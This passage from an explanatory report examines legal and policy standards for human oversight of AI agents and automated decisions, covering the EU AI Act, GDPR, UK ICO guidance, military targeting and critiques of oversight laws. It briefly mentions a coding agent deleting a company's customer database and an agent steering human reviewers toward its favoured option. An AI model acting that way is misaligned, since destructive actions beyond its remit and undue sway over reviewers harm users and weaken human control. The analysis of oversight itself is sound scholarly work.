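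Many of the agents that cause trouble are therefore not covered by these rules. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's customer database was doing ordinary software maintenance, which isn't a listed use. The research leader's correspondence agent isn't covered either, although it probably would be if she asked it to screen applicants for a job in her group. The woman who wanted a shelf bracket has no duties as a deployer, because the definition quoted by the German engineering association VDE excludes personal, non-professional use.

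This scheme is hard to apply to general-purpose agents because it relies on each system having an intended purpose, and a user can change an office agent's purpose with one sentence. For example, a manager might ask an agent that has been tidying personnel files to rank the staff for redundancy. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The manager's employer could then be responsible for designing effective oversight into an agent that another company built.

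Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before using the agent, and to define the points at which a person must approve its actions. This advice would have been useful to PocketOS, but the framework is voluntary.

### Decisions made without a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

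In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million under these rules. Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority's deputy chair said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", as Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports. Uber has appealed.

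The UK has relaxed its version of the rule. The country's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been able to automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive information, such as health records.

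#### What makes involvement meaningful

UK law now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says that for involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
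- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take account of the relevant data and factors.

She should do this for every decision about a person, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because they would miss some people's cases. Designing the system doesn't count either, because that happens before anyone knows whom it will affect.

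By this standard, only the first stage of Utah's acne pilot would have meaningful human involvement, because in the later stages physicians review cases only afterwards. UK law permits automation with safeguards, so a British company could still run the later stages, but it would have to meet the stricter conditions for health data.

The draft guidance is also hard to reconcile with anticipatory oversight. Suppose a landlord uses an agent to choose tenants. He writes careful rules for it, reads its records every Friday and improves the rules. Baum and colleagues would say he is exercising control. The ICO would probably still treat each refusal as a solely automated decision, because nobody considered the applicant before the agent refused her.

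There is a small exception when a person sets a simple rule and software merely applies it, because the ICO regards the decision as the person's. Its example is a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. An AI agent that rejected every applicant with a dog might qualify, but one that judged whether applicants seemed reliable would not.

The law and the philosophical account differ here because the law protects the applicant, while the philosophical account protects the landlord. The landlord wants the agent to make good choices overall, and improving the rules on Friday helps with that, but it doesn't give the applicant what she wants, which is for someone to consider her case.

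#### Fewer rights when a person signs

Involving a person can also reduce the applicant's protection. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the new UK safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the outcome. If a landlord properly reviews the agent's recommendation and follows it, the applicant loses the right these rules give to contest the decision.

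ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says employers can either involve a person properly or automate and provide the safeguards. This choice is reasonable if reviewers make up their own minds. But an employer could be tempted to add a hurried reviewer and claim that the safeguards no longer apply. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

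An agent can sway even sincere reviewers. The experts in the coin-flip trial would probably have met most of the ICO's criteria, but they usually chose whichever option the agent favoured.

Huq finds a further safeguard for public bodies in older law. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, an education secretary had ordered a council to go ahead with abolishing its grammar schools, partly because he doubted that it could select pupils in time without the teachers' help. Lord Diplock found that the secretary hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether it could. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should likewise check whether the system is suitable and reliable, in addition to the facts of the case.

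An official who knew nothing about the program behind a recommendation would breach the duty to make reasonable inquiries. But courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made, so a minimal investigation might be lawful. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough. Huq thinks it can adapt, because the more officials rely on a system, the more important information about that system becomes to a rational decision.

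The ICO is still working out how to apply data protection law to agents. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes one of its officials, Richard Nevinson, as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The regulator gave companies until 20 November 2026 to submit evidence on questions such as who counts as the controller, the party legally responsible for how an agent uses personal data. The answers will help shape a statutory code, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

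### When is a human in the loop not enough?

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. It wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's summary, calls for stronger rules on automated decisions, a new AI law and a single regulator.

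The Joint Committee on Human Rights' full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also objects that powerful AI developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm. This resembles the moral crumple zone, except that a whole organisation takes the blame instead of one employee. The report is not binding, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

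*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) proposes three tests of whether human involvement is substantive: controllability, authority and contestability. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, argues that control depends on the whole arrangement around the reviewer, including what she knows, how much time she has and whether she can technically intervene. She also needs real permission to disagree. The person affected needs to know that AI was involved, understand enough to challenge the decision and have somewhere effective to take that challenge.

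Suppose a benefits officer has eight hours to review 200 refusals recommended by an AI system. She has an override button but only 144 seconds for each case, so it is doubtful that she can control the decisions. Her manager makes her write a justification when she overrides the system but not when she agrees with it, which weakens her authority. The refusal letters don't mention AI, so claimants can't challenge its part in the decision. The agency could still truthfully say that a human reviews every case.

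Crick's third test concerns appeals, which most accounts of control leave out. A good appeals process can correct mistakes that the officer missed, and it lets claimants supply facts that neither she nor the system had. But it can't replace the first two tests, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

### Weapons

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the US, a Defense Department directive requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". It doesn't require a human in the loop, and the appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

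In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should stop describing human oversight in terms of loops. DiNapoli objects that the term sets no standard for how much a person must contribute, and that people can put someone in or on the loop just by redefining the loop. For example, the US Air Force is developing unmanned aircraft that take broad direction from the pilot of a crewed plane. If one of them leaves its mission to deal with a threat to the pilot, it isn't obvious whether the pilot is in the loop, on it or outside it.

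He would make meaningful human control the standard for choosing and attacking targets, and apply it at several stages of a system's development and use. He thinks US practice already comes close to this in a disjointed way, but he identifies a gap in the rules on target development, the work of finding and assessing possible targets. Software that only suggests targets can strongly influence whom people attack, even though it leaves the attack to them.

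The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so a few states can block a treaty that most others want. Countries also still disagree about what meaningful human control requires.

#### A thousand targets in a day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows that saying "a human decides" may tell us little. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

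A single team approving the targets one after another could hardly have examined any of them. But fifty teams sharing the work would have had an average of 72 minutes per target, and analysts may have studied some targets long before the war. The number of people involved isn't public, so the rate alone doesn't show that they rushed. A claim that people made every decision therefore needs details such as how many people there were, how long they took and how often they rejected a target.

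One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Even if a human made the final decision, it could still have been a poor safeguard. If the intelligence was out of date, even a careful officer might have approved the target without a second source to check it against, which the Americans had in the false alarm of 1980.

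#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that it wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that in October the company asked for a rehearing.

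The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, however, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

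Both Anthropic and the government could claim to be defending human control. Anthropic wanted to rule out certain uses in advance, much as a principal sets limits for an agent. The government can reply that elected leaders and military commanders should control a country's weapons, and that a supplier answers to neither voters nor the chain of command. This is a fairly strong argument about who should set the limits, but it doesn't show that there should be none.

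### Do oversight laws give false reassurance?

In 2022 the scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required meaningful human input. Green found that these policies often relied on people for tasks that, according to the research, they can't do reliably, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong.

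He also thought that oversight rules could make matters worse. An agency that wants to use a flawed or controversial algorithm can point to the official who reviews it, which may reassure the public, and can blame that official if something goes wrong. On this view, oversight helps to legitimise systems that the agency might otherwise have had to abandon.

Green proposed requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before using it. They would have to show that it suits the decision in question and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the justification and reject it.

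#### The case for a duty to oversee

Defenders of oversight laws can reply that a duty is useful even when overseers make mistakes, because it establishes who is accountable. Without Article 26, a company could say that the hiring program rejected April and that nobody there had made a decision. The article requires the company to appoint a capable overseer, give that person authority and keep records. If the company appointed Herbert without training him, April's lawyers could point to that specific failure.

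Another argument for human oversight doesn't depend on accuracy. *Better together* calls involving people in AI decisions a "normative and political choice", which a society might make even if machines could do the overseeing. People may want decisions about them to involve someone they can question.

The reply works best when the duty falls on an organisation with the power to change the system. The Dutch regulator fined Uber rather than an individual employee, and Uber has stopped the violations. A duty on an individual reviewer could have the effect Green feared. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly warns against scapegoating people whose position in a system gives them little real influence.

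But deciding who is responsible doesn't prevent the harm. April would rather have had the interview than a good legal case. Lawmakers can require both an accountable organisation and evidence that its overseers catch mistakes, so they can adopt Green's proposal without giving up the benefits of a duty.

#### How could anyone prove that oversight works?

Compliance with oversight requirements is difficult to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which need few resources but may reveal little, and experiments on real overseers, which need more and depend heavily on the setting. A checklist could confirm that Herbert had attended a course and had an override button, but it wouldn't show whether he ever noticed a bad ranking.

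A company could test a human reviewer by hiding 30 known mistakes among the reviewer's ordinary cases over several months. A reviewer who caught all 30 would probably miss fewer than one in ten mistakes of that kind. If the reviewer caught only four, the company would have to find another way to protect applicants, regardless of the checklist. The company would need to repeat the test when the program or the reviewer's workload changed. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous assessment of this sort.

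Such tests are expensive for a small company, and they cover only mistakes that testers already know how to plant. They would be most worthwhile where an error could lead to someone losing a job, a home or their liberty. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts shows that a company can run such a test on a large scale. Under a rule like Green's, an agency that planned to rely on similar prompts would have had to explain why reviewers who approved most of the dangerous commands were an adequate safeguard.
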